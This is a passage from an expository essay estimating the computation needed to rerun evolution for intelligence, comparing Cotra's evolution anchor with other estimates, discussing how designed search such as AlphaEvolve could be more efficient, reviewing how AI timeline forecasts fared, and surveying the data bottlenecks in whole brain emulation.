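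The two calculations are easier to compare as totals. In the table, the totals for Shulman and Bostrom are their speeds multiplied by the number of seconds in a year, and the speed for Cotra is her total divided by the same number.

| Estimate | Neurons alive at once | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s needed to finish in a year | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, low end as printed | 10²⁵ | 0.001 | 10³¹ | 3 × 10³⁸ |
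| Same count, groups of neurons | 10²⁵ | 1 | 10³⁴ | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| Same count, very simple neurons | 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Same count, Hodgkin-Huxley neurons | 10²⁵ | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Same count, most detailed neurons | 10²⁵ | 12 billion | 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵¹ |
| Cotra | 3 × 10²³ | 33 | 3 × 10³³ | 10⁴¹ |

Cotra's total is close to Shulman and Bostrom's lowest estimate, partly by coincidence. They assumed about 33 times as many neurons running for three times as long, but their lowest estimate uses a group model, which needs about a thirty-third as much computation per neuron as she allowed.

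### Newer counts of small animals

The 1952 insect figure has held up better than one might expect. In 2023 Yuval Rosenberg and colleagues used measurements from about 500 sites to estimate in *Science Advances* that the world's soils contain about 10¹⁹ arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and crustaceans. But about 95 per cent of these were mites and springtails, most of them no more than a few millimetres long. If each of those has 3,000 neurons and the rest have as many as a fruit fly, soil arthropods have about 8 × 10²² neurons, about a twelfth of the 10²⁴ that Shulman and Bostrom attributed to insects. This total leaves out arthropods living above ground, whose numbers are less certain.

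Johan van den Hoogen and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2019 that the top 15 centimetres of the world's soil contain about 4.4 × 10²⁰ nematodes. This is a little under half the figure Cotra used, and it leaves out deeper soil and the seabed. With 300 neurons each, these worms would have 1.3 × 10²³ neurons in total, more than all the soil arthropods combined.

Together the two groups have about 2 × 10²³ neurons. Multiplying by ten to account for everything else, as Shulman and Bostrom did, gives 2 × 10²⁴, a fifth of their total. The factor of ten is a guess, and the largest part of it is the allowance for sea animals. But an error of a factor of five, or even fifty, matters little when the computation needed to simulate each neuron is uncertain by ten orders of magnitude.

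Counts of living animals are also a poor guide to past populations. There were no insects for roughly the first half of the billion years that Shulman and Bostrom allowed, and probably no neurons for the first few hundred million. Their total is therefore too high, though again not by enough to matter much.

### Counting only our own ancestors

Nearly all of these animals belonged to lineages that did not lead to humans. A beetle that lived 100 million years ago passed none of its genes on to us, so one could argue that its brain was not part of the search that produced ours.

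Nobody knows how large our ancestral populations were, but Shulman and Bostrom's figure for early humans gives a starting point. If the ancestral line always had about 10¹⁸ neurons, as ten million people would, there would have been 3 × 10¹⁵ ancestors when they were worm-like and had 300 neurons each, and 14 billion when they had brains like a mouse's. The total computation would be seven orders of magnitude smaller than for simulating all animals. With very simple neurons, it would fall from 3 × 10⁴⁴ to 3 × 10³⁷ FLOP.

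Cotra's total would also shrink. She gave her "average ancestor" the population of all nematodes, but only one species at a time can be our ancestor. Biologists have described roughly 25,000 nematode species. If her 10²¹ worms were spread evenly over that many species, each would have 4 × 10¹⁶ members, and simulating one species for the whole period would take 4 × 10³⁶ FLOP.

Simulating only the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees would take even less computation. Ten million brains running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, Carlsmith's central figure for a human brain, would use about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP over that period. This estimate is high because early members of our branch had much smaller brains. However, starting the simulation at that point would require a working model of an ape.

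The smaller totals depend on hindsight. Someone watching the Earth 500 million years ago could not have known which small sea animal would have intelligent descendants, so a blind rerun would have to simulate all the candidates. Other lineages also mattered as predators, prey and competitors, and an ancestor with nothing to hunt or escape from might never have evolved a large brain. An engineer could perhaps simulate those animals more crudely than the ancestors. The count for all animals is therefore a better estimate of what evolution used, while the ancestral count gives a rough idea of how far an engineer might reduce that number by knowing in advance which lineage to follow.

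### The cost of an environment

None of these totals includes the environment the animals lived in. Sempere objected that nobody can work out what a neuron will do without knowing what stimuli reach it, and those depend on the animal's environment. Even a program that learns to play Go needs a simulated board. Simulating a Go board takes almost no computation, but it isn't clear how rich an environment has to be for intelligence to evolve in it.

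Sempere gave two examples of the computing power a simulated world might need. The computer game Minecraft needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, while a £1.2 billion supercomputer for simulating the atmosphere runs at 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt calculated how much such worlds would add to Cotra's total. Running the Minecraft hardware for the whole period of 10¹⁶ seconds would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and an older atmospheric simulator would take about 4 × 10²⁹. Even Sempere's supercomputer would use only 6 × 10³² FLOP, less than a hundred-millionth of Cotra's 10⁴¹.

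These examples seem to need little computation because each is a single world with little detail around any one animal. A reader of Sempere's essay considered the more demanding case of simulating the Earth's whole surface. If the neurons take 10²⁵ FLOP/s, using another 4 × 10²⁴ for the environment would not noticeably change the total. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so each 10-by-10-metre patch would get nearly 10¹² FLOP/s, about as much as a good graphics card provides. The reader thought this was probably enough for a detailed physical simulation, especially as patches with no animals in them could use less.

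The same budget divided among the 10²¹ worms would give each only 4,000 FLOP/s to simulate its surroundings. Giving every worm 10¹¹ FLOP/s, a fifth of what Minecraft needs, would raise the total to 10⁴⁸ FLOP, 10 million times Cotra's figure.

A worm with 300 neurons probably doesn't need a detailed environment. It can notice only a few features of its surroundings, so a simulation could leave out the rest without affecting its behaviour. If the detail each animal needs grows with its brain, simulating the environment might take about as much computation as simulating the neurons, which would increase the total by a small factor at most. Game-playing AI gives some support for this, since running the player has taken roughly as much computation as running the game. Ahuja and Schmidt considered using the limits of animals' senses to decide how much detail to include, but pointed out that this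 overlooks organisms such as microbes, which influenced our evolution even though our ancestors couldn't see them.

Other readers thought the environment might take very little computation, because much AI training already uses existing text and images. But recorded data can't react to what a learner does. The Go program AlphaGo began by imitating expert players and then improved by playing against itself, which required a simulated board that responded to each move. Simulating many animals that affect one another may also be hard to divide among separate computers, so a search could take a very long time even if enough total computation were available.

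The highest estimates come from assuming that the simulation must include individual atoms. A blogger writing as Meandering Moose multiplied 10¹⁰ people by 10²⁸ atoms each, by 10⁶ for other life and the environment, and by 10¹⁶ seconds. At 1 FLOP per atom per second, this comes to 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt thought that 1 FLOP was almost certainly too little for an atom and that the factor of 10⁶ was arbitrary. They also doubted that every atom in every human had mattered to the evolution of intelligence.

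Shulman and Bostrom had already considered the objection that the simulated world must be realistic. They accepted that complete physical accuracy would require an infeasible amount of computation, but thought an environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. They also rejected giving the candidates robot bodies to avoid that computation, because robots have to act in real time and repeating important evolutionary developments with them might take millions of years.

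Ahuja and Schmidt originally planned to find the simplest environment in which intelligence could evolve. They gave up after about 15 hours, partly because they saw a problem with the question itself. The evolution anchor is supposed to rest on what evolution did, so researchers who guess which parts of the world evolution could have done without are estimating something else. Sempere did not claim to know the size of the error either. He recommended only small changes to people's forecasts, between 0.1 and 10 per cent for most of them.

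### Limits set by energy

Another way to estimate the total is to start from the energy available on Earth, which is well known and limits how much computation can happen. Ege Erdil, whose calculation Ahuja and Schmidt describe, treated the planet as a computer powered by about 4 × 10²⁴ joules of sunlight a year. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at 3 degrees above absolute zero, roughly the temperature of empty space, takes at least 3 × 10⁻²³ joules. The Earth could therefore erase at most about 10⁴⁷ bits a year.

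Erdil then reduced this number for four reasons:

- The Earth's surface is about 100 times warmer than empty space, which takes off two orders of magnitude.
- Each FLOP probably needs 100 to 1,000 bit erasures, which takes off two or three.
- Real physical systems use far more energy than Landauer's minimum, which takes off four or five.
- Most of the energy did nothing for evolution, which takes off two or three.

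These reductions total 10 to 13 orders of magnitude, leaving 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ FLOP a year. Erdil settled on 10³⁶, which comes to 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years. He would add as many as six orders of magnitude if evolution needed many planets to succeed once. The figure for the energy supply is reliable, but the last two reductions are guesses, and together they could easily be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

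Ahuja and Schmidt tried to reduce the guesswork by using the human brain as a standard of efficiency. They argued that the average joule reaching the Earth surely produced less computation than a joule used by a human brain, since much sunlight warms the air or reflects back into space. Multiplying the energy reaching the Earth by the brain's FLOP per joule should therefore give an upper limit. They got 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the brain's energy consumption alone and 2 × 10⁴⁰ using the whole body's. Both results are slightly below Cotra's 10⁴¹.

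The method as they describe it gives a much larger number. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP from each joule. Over a billion years the Earth receives 4 × 10³³ joules, so the limit should be:

4 × 10³³ joules × 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule = 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP

This is about three million times the figure Ahuja and Schmidt reported. Their calculation must contain either an error or a further reduction that their report does not describe. They published the report as an unpolished draft, and until someone explains the difference, it is not good evidence that Cotra's total is too high.

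Some further reduction is reasonable, because very little of the energy in sunlight reaches a nervous system. Plants store only about a thousandth of that energy as food. If animals get a tenth of that food and spend a twentieth of their energy on nervous tissue, the tissue receives about 2 × 10¹⁹ joules a year. At the human brain's efficiency, that would support about 10⁴² FLOP over a billion years. The two fractions for animals are only illustrative, but they show that the available energy could have supported a total near Cotra's.

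A simulation can use far more energy than the process it copies, so an energy limit on what brains computed does not limit the computation needed to simulate them. The most detailed simulation in the table would take 4 × 10⁵¹ FLOP, over a million times Erdil's estimate. In a living neuron, charged atoms flow through open channels, but a computer has to calculate that flow in thousands of pieces of the cell, many times each millisecond. The energy estimates based on brains also leave out the computation needed to simulate an environment.

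### How far present computers fall short

El Capitan, the fastest supercomputer on the November 2025 Top500 list, runs at about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, around 170 times as fast as the K computer in 2011. At that rate, the top speed grows tenfold every six years or slightly more, close to the pace Shulman and Bostrom assumed. El Capitan is still about 16 orders of magnitude too slow to rerun evolution in a year with the simplest models, and about 26 orders too slow with the most detailed.

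Clusters built for AI are faster but work at lower precision. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips can in theory reach 10²⁰ FLOP/s, but even at that speed, Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP would take about 30 trillion years, more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

Training runs are a fairer comparison for Cotra's figure, since she meant it as an amount of training compute. In 2022 Epoch AI noted that training Google's language model PaLM had used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 17 orders of magnitude less than the evolution anchor. Epoch has since estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, among the largest published estimates for any model. It has also found that training compute for leading models grows four- to fivefold a year.

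The next table shows how long it would take to get from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to several of the totals above. One column assumes training compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year. The other assumes budgets stay fixed and the price of computation halves every two and a half years, the rate Cotra used. Both columns are calculations from these assumptions, not forecasts.

| Total to reach | FLOP | Years at 4.5-fold annual growth | Years if only prices fall |
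|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestral line, very simple neurons | 3 × 10³⁷ | 17 | 90 |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ | 22 | 119 |
| All animals, very simple neurons | 3 × 10⁴⁴ | 27 | 148 |
| All animals, most detailed neurons | 4 × 10⁵¹ | 38 | 207 |

The shorter times are unrealistic because much of the recent growth came from spending more money, and spending cannot keep growing like that for decades. A dollar currently buys about 10¹⁸ FLOP on rented chips, so 10⁴¹ FLOP would cost about 10²³ dollars, or nearly a billion years of the world's economic output. Even the longer times may be too short. Cotra expected prices to stop falling after six orders of magnitude, and she assumed that no project would spend more than 1 per cent of the largest country's annual output. If computation became a million times cheaper than today, her evolution anchor would cost nearly a thousand years of world output.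 Nobody will rerun evolution in full on computers of this kind, so the argument from evolutionary algorithms works only if the search is vastly more efficient than nature's.

Ahuja and Schmidt also doubted whether you can tell much from a FLOP count about how close AI is to human intelligence. They cited an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. By Cotra's figures, the animals alive at any moment in our evolutionary past did that much computation in about two seconds. GPT-4 can write essays and computer programs, though taken literally, the comparison would make it no more capable than whatever evolution can produce in two seconds.

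Later progress has made it seem even less likely that advanced AI will require as much computation as the evolution anchor. An episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) said that Cotra's report had foreseen the gains from larger training runs, but that its central date for advanced AI, in the 2050s, no longer seemed plausible. The episode placed most current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s. If advanced AI arrives in that period, its developers will almost certainly have used far less than 10⁴¹ FLOP.

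## How far designed search can undercut evolution

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a computer search might have to be as much as thirty orders of magnitude more efficient than natural selection to be feasible. A gain that large is more plausible than it sounds, because natural selection was not directed at producing intelligence and much of its work contributed nothing to it.

### Where natural selection wastes effort

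Animals live or die for many reasons unrelated to intelligence. Immune systems and parasites, for example, keep evolving against each other, which does not improve intelligence. Even a useful improvement in intelligence may fail to spread, because a better brain can need more food and take longer to mature. In a very dangerous environment, an animal may die before it benefits from its ability to learn. An engineer can score candidates on intelligence alone, without penalizing energy use, and let each one run long enough to use what it learns.

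Evolution also repeats the same lethal mutations. If one birth in 100,000 carries a certain fatal mutation, a species with a billion births a year loses 10,000 offspring to it every year. A program can record failed changes and avoid repeating them. It can also use similarities between mutations. If most changes to one part of a design ruin it, the program can try changing other parts instead.

Evolution can get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse even though a very different design would be better. In the vertebrate eye, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and exit through a gap between those cells, which causes a blind spot. Octopus eyes have the fibres behind and no blind spot, but no series of small improvements seems to lead from the vertebrate arrangement to the octopus one. An engineer can make larger changes, keep some low-scoring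 candidates in case their descendants do better, or set tests that get harder gradually, so that small improvements always earn a higher score.

Finally, testing intelligence the way nature does takes a lot of computation. Simulating the brain of a mouse that lives for two years means simulating about 17,500 hours. If one hour of well-chosen problems ranked the candidates equally well, the engineer would need four orders of magnitude less computation to simulate their brains, and she would not have to simulate a realistic world. But she would have to know that the problems select for the right ability, because candidates bred to solve mazes may become good only at mazes.

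For all Shulman and Bostrom knew, designed search could save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude of computation, and the argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on the size of that saving. Simulating all animals, using very simple model neurons, takes about 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP. Saving five orders of magnitude would leave about six trillion times the estimated training compute of Grok 4, and saving ten would leave 60 million times. If the saving were 25 orders of magnitude, a single H100 chip running at its theoretical peak could finish the search in under nine hours.

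### How much information selection adds in a generation

Another way to judge the waste is to measure selection in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities, so halving a set of candidates supplies one bit. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, an online essay, gives the example of two parents with 16 children, of whom two survive and reproduce. Getting from 16 to two takes three halvings, or three bits.

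In 1999 the physicist David MacKay calculated how much information a species could gain per generation with and without sex. His model genome has *G* positions, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. In each generation the population doubles and the less fit half dies. The population gains at most about one bit per generation if children differ from their parents only by mutation, and on the order of √*G* bits with sex.

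Suppose *G* is 10,000 and every position starts at random. The average individual has 5,000 good positions, with a standard deviation of 50. The fitter half averages about 5,040. When its members mate, mixing their genes produces a new generation with nearly the same spread around this higher average, so selection can add roughly another 40. Without mixing, good mutations that arise in separate families cannot combine, and most disappear when one family displaces the others. For a genome of 10⁸ bits, MacKay's limit with sex is on the order of 10,000 bits per generation. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) gives the same two limits for this kind of selection.

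Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, rejected MacKay's higher limit. He had argued in 1995 that, with or without sex, a species gains at most about log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation, where *N* is the average number of offspring per couple. For 16 offspring, that is three bits. Worden counts only information that shows up in bodies and behaviour. His main objection is that MacKay assumes each good position in the genome adds the same amount of fitness regardless of the others. In a living cell, a chain of chemical reactions stops if one enzyme fails, however good the others are, so fitness behaves more like a product than a sum.

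Worden expects the design of the brain to gain less than one bit per generation. At 20 years per generation, the past two million years contain about 100,000 human generations, so by his estimate evolution added less than 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes, to the brain's design in that time. His objection to MacKay's assumption is strongest for new organs, whose parts must all work together. The assumption is more realistic for traits such as height, which depend on thousands of genes with small and roughly additive effects. Some of the growth of the human brain may have been of this kind, so the gain could have exceeded 12 kilobytes.

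Even under MacKay's limit, natural selection looks very wasteful. At Cotra's 10,000 FLOP/s per worm, a nematode species with 4 × 10¹⁶ members performs about 10²⁶ FLOP in a three-day generation, a fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4. It gains between about one bit and about 10,000 bits in that time. Neither limit rises with population size, so an engineer might do as well with far fewer worms. If a million were enough, that would cut the computation by more than ten orders of magnitude. The reduction would be smaller if progress depended on rare mutations, which appear sooner in a large population.

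### One score or a direction for every parameter

The adjustable numbers in an artificial neural network are called parameters. A program can search for good values by trying random changes and favouring those that score well, much as evolution does. Or it can use gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the network's error, then adjusts every parameter to reduce that error.

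Suppose a network has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its error is (*a* − 3)² + (*b* + 1)². Both start at 0, so the error is 10. A random trial raises both by 0.1, and the error falls to 9.62. This score shows that the combined change helped, but not that raising *b* increased the error. Gradient descent calculates a slope for each parameter, −6 for *a* and 2 for *b*. It then moves each parameter against its slope by a tenth of the slope's size, which raises *a* by 0.6 and lowers *b* by 0.2, and the error falls to 6.4.

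Someone who had only scores could estimate the same slopes by changing one parameter at a time. That takes three trials here, one at the starting point and one for each of the two parameters, but it would take a million and one trials for a million parameters. Backpropagation, the standard way of calculating slopes, finds all of them with roughly as much computation as three trials. For a million parameters, this reduces the computation by more than five orders of magnitude, and the reduction grows with the size of the network.

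The saving is not always so large. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Their program made many slightly altered copies of a network, let each copy play, and moved the parameters towards the alterations that scored well. The only feedback from each round of play was a single number, the score. On most Atari games, the method needed three to ten times as much play to match A3C, a well-known gradient-based method of the time. But it needed only about a third as much computation for the same amount of play, partly because it skipped backpropagation. With about the same total computation as the published A3C results, it did better on 23 games and worse on 28.

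The gap was small partly because A3C also had to learn from scores. Backpropagation can work back through the network but not through the game, so A3C had to estimate its slopes from the results of play. Salimans and colleagues showed that the basic form of such estimates gets noisier as games get longer, while the noise in their own method doesn't depend on length. The number of parameters can also make a search look harder than it is. If two parameters do the same job, the search doesn't have to get each one right separately.

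Gradients help much more in the first and usually longest stage of training a language model, when the model learns to predict the next piece of text. The model gets feedback on every prediction, so a thousand words provide about a thousand corrections, whereas a game might provide a single score. A computer can also calculate the gradient exactly for each batch of text. The 2017 comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much computation gradients save in this kind of training.

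### Evolution as training or as the discovery of a learner

Cotra's evolution anchor treats the whole of evolution as one long training run. On another view, evolution did the job of a programmer. It found a learning algorithm, and the training happens during each person's life. The relevant total is then the computation one brain performs while growing up. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and with about 10⁹ seconds in the first 32 years of life, this comes to:

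10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

This is 17 orders of magnitude less than the evolution anchor. According to Epoch AI, Cotra's own lifetime estimate started from a higher figure, about 10²⁷ FLOP. She thought this was far too low, partly because the things people build tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, and settled on a median of 10²⁸ FLOP.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019) that the genome is too small to store the brain's wiring diagram, which is a reason to doubt that evolution trained the brain directly. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters of two bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits. A brain with 10¹¹ neurons and 1,000 synapses per neuron has 10¹⁴ synapses. Specifying which neuron each synapse connects to takes about 37 bits, since 2³⁷ is roughly 10¹¹, so the whole diagram takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times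 more than the genome can hold. The genome can therefore only contain rules for growing a brain, such as which types of cell should connect.

Zador thought evolution had produced rules for wiring the brain that build in much of an animal's behaviour. A colt can walk within hours of birth, for example, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. He therefore saw training an artificial network as the counterpart of both an animal's learning and some of its evolution.

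The genome's small size doesn't show that its contents were easy to find. A safe's 30-digit combination contains only about 100 bits but is practically impossible to guess. The lifetime estimate applies if engineers already have a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, and the evolution anchor applies if they must find one by blind search. Real engineers are somewhere in between. Cotra's genome anchor describes one such case, in which gradients guide an evolution-like search over as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Its median estimate is about 10³³ FLOP.

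Training runs have already passed the simple lifetime total. In 2022, PaLM used about 2.5 times that much compute but did not come close to the range of an adult's abilities. Grok 4 used about 500 times the lifetime total. Unless Carlsmith's figure for the brain is much too low, either these models learn less efficiently than people do, or people start life with a large advantage.

### Evolutionary search with language models

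Some of the most successful recent evolutionary algorithms use a language model to make the mutations. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes one such system, also called AlphaEvolve, that searches for better computer programs. The user describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, a program that scores the candidates. The evaluator is the fitness function, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains.

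*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to speed up calculations on encrypted data. In each round of the search, AlphaEvolve takes earlier programs from a database and has a language model modify them. It compiles the new versions, runs the evaluator on them, and adds only the best correct ones to the database. To avoid getting stuck at a local optimum, it also keeps the programs varied, for instance by evolving several populations separately.

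AlphaEvolve has been used to schedule work in data centres, design circuits and speed up matrix multiplication, according to the survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025). The technology site BestHub reports that researchers tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, and that it matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent of them and improved on it for about 20 per cent. One improvement was an arrangement in 11 dimensions of 593 equal spheres that touch a central sphere without overlapping, a problem where the aim is to fit as many spheres as possible.

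Several groups have built open-source successors to AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents one that equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, though the two systems' computing budgets were not matched. With equal budgets, it beat two other successors, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine problems. Google Cloud now offers AlphaEvolve to customers.

A language model trained on large amounts of code can avoid many changes that would obviously break a program, so AlphaEvolve wastes less effort on lethal mutations. But each mutation takes much more computation. Mutating the simulated beetle took ten FLOP, while a language model that uses 10¹¹ parameters to write each word or part of a word needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a thousand of them. This is worthwhile only if one informed suggestion helps as much as a huge number of random ones. The suggestions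 also come from a model trained on human work, so AlphaEvolve's success doesn't show that a search starting from nothing could produce intelligence.

AlphaEvolve works well in mathematics and programming partly because a computer can check the answers. Even there, writing a good evaluator is hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using the system for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. An evolutionary search for general intelligence would need an evaluator that takes little compute to run and that candidates can't satisfy with narrow tricks, and nobody has one.

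### What present AI models show

Current AI models support the assumption behind the argument from problem difficulty, that engineers are at least roughly as good as blind selection at producing intelligence. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete about half of its test tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, and perhaps longer ones. Engineers did not need evolution's computation to produce whatever abilities these models have, since even the largest published estimates of training compute are more than 14 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

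The comparison overstates the efficiency of designed search, however, because language models learn from text that people wrote, and the training total excludes the evolution that produced those people. It also excludes the decades in which researchers, using their own evolved brains, tried out learning algorithms and discarded most of them. The models therefore show that intelligent designers with a large supply of human writing can do without most of evolution's search, but not how much computation a search would need without such designers or writing.

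Engineers may not have found everything that evolution did. A model that completes half of METR's 16-hour tasks still fails the other half, and METR's tasks are mostly in software and similar fields, where success is easy to check. Language models also need far more text than people do. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion words and parts of words, more than 100,000 times as many. This may be because evolution found a better learning algorithm or better starting wiring than engineers have. Engineers may not need to match it if text and computation stay cheap enough, but doing without it would be harder in fields with little recorded data.

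### Yudkowsky's criticism and how the forecast fared

Cotra used her anchors to forecast when advanced AI would become affordable, and according to Epoch AI, her model gave it a 47 per cent chance of arriving before 2050. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that the brain and a future AI would use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost useless for estimating the amount the other needs. A brain runs on 20 watts, for example, but nobody would expect human-level AI to arrive as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He also expected that if existing methods weren't going to succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better one first, which would make the calculation irrelevant.

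Cotra's framework is a partial answer to the charge that the anchors ignore new ideas. It estimates when developers could afford to train an advanced model by brute force, without assuming that AI must work like a brain or evolve like one. Epoch AI describes this as a "soft upper bound" on when such AI might arrive. A better method would only bring the date forward. Cotra also allowed for steady improvement in algorithms, and accepted that her model probably gave too low a chance of advanced AI by the later dates, because researchers would have found other routes by then. But an upper bound is much less useful than a forecast if the new ideas come early.

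*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, found that Cotra's forecast had been roughly right about spending and the price of computation but had made a large error about algorithmic progress, which she admitted to having studied least. She relied mainly on a finding that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for advanced AI, because image classification was a narrow problem that many researchers could work on directly. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks, where easy improvements remain, than on old ones.

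The essay combines growth in computation with growth in efficiency. Forecasters had expected the combined total to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, the expected rate would produce a 600-fold increase and the actual rate a 140,000-fold increase. In 2025 John Crox put the newer figures into a version of the model that Tom Davidson had published two years earlier, and the predicted date for artificial general intelligence moved from 2043 to 2030. The corrected model is still untested because 2030 has not arrived.

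Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's forecast of the 2050s was too late, but so far the reason has been that existing methods improved faster than she assumed. He had emphasised a change of method, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds none since 2020 large enough to count as the kind he expected. The evolution anchor hardly affected Cotra's date, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out. According to the essay, keeping only an estimate based on the human brain, for tasks lasting hours to days, would have given almost the same forecast.

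## What it takes to emulate a whole brain

Emulating a brain would skip evolution's search by copying what the search produced. Researchers would have to record the activity of an animal's neurons while it is alive, map the connections between them after it dies, and build a model from both. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude, in a short summary of their survey, that a shortage of experimental data now limits the field more than hardware or algorithms do.

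### Recording the living brain

A recording tracks the activity of each observed neuron in a living animal over time. Researchers use these recordings to set a model's parameters and later to check its predictions.

Electrodes detect spikes with millisecond precision, but they pick up only nearby neurons, usually hundreds to a few thousand, and they damage tissue when inserted. Calcium imaging can record far more neurons, and has recorded about a million at once in the mouse cortex. Researchers genetically modify neurons to make a protein that glows when the cell is active, then film the glow through a microscope. But they often capture only 1 to 30 images a second, too few to separate individual spikes, and light does not travel far through opaque tissue. Voltage imaging, a newer method, can show single spikes and has recorded tens of thousands of neurons in young zebrafish, although only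 in short recordings.

Zanichelli and colleagues report in their survey that nobody has recorded an entire brain at the level of single neurons in any animal. The best coverage they report is about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish, which have about 100,000 neurons, and about half the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. These recordings last minutes to hours, and researchers often have to hold the animal's head still, so the data cover little of its normal behaviour.

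*Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Schons, the survey's project lead, estimates that recording every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements a second for a mouse and 17 trillion for a human. The best calcium recordings make about 20 million (a million neurons, 20 times a second), which is 700 times too few for the mouse. According to the survey's summary, the capacity to collect such data has grown roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, reaching the required capacity would take another 40 years for a mouse and about 85 for a human, and physical limits on getting signals out of living tissue may stop the growth before then.

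Even a complete recording of neural activity may not show which neurons drive which. Suppose neurons B and C always spike together and neuron D spikes just afterwards. B might drive D, or C might, or both. Switching B off while leaving C alone would help distinguish these possibilities. Researchers can do this with optogenetics, which uses light to turn genetically modified neurons on or off. Models therefore need data from experiments that interfere with the brain as well as from passive observation.

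Scanners outside the skull can cover the whole human brain without surgery, but they cannot pick out single neurons. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project that will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of MRI and magnetoencephalography data from roughly 100 people. MRI tracks blood flow, and magnetoencephalography measures the brain's magnetic fields. The planned model, which Stanford calls a digital twin, may predict scans well, but it could not emulate the brain at the level of neurons, because the scans do not record single neurons.

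### Turning a brain into a map

Mapping a brain destroys it, because researchers preserve it with chemicals, remove it and cut it into sections, often only tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Cutting can damage the tissue or leave gaps. When Google and the Janelia Research Campus mapped a male fruit fly, the blocks of tissue did not quite meet at the edges. Michał Januszewski of Google said in the International Business Times article *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that the team used a generative AI model to make the tissue look continuous, which made the later steps easier.

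The sections then go under an electron microscope, which produces greyscale images with details about 10 nanometres across. These show the outlines of cells and the positions of synapses, but little about their chemistry. Expansion microscopy may solve this problem. Researchers soak the tissue in a polymer that swells, stretching the tissue to up to 20 times its original size. An ordinary light microscope can resolve details down to about 200 nanometres, which corresponds to about 10 nanometres in the original brain when the tissue has grown 20-fold. Fluorescent dyes can then mark particular proteins, including the receptors that affect how a synapse works.

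A team that scans a human brain cannot redo the scan if it later discovers that it needed a different dye or a finer image. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition?* identifies this as the central risk, and a reason to complete at least one mouse brain first.

Next, software lines up the images and follows each cell from one section to the next. It produces a three-dimensional shape for every neuron and a list of synapses. It sometimes splits one neuron into several pieces or merges two into one. A merger gives the model a cell with connections that no real cell has.

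People have to find and correct these errors. According to Schons, proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has more branches. At 25 minutes each, proofreading the fly's 140,000 neurons would take about 58,000 hours, or a year's work for 29 people. At 40 hours each, proofreading the mouse's 70 million neurons would take 2.8 billion hours, or a year's work for 1.4 million people.

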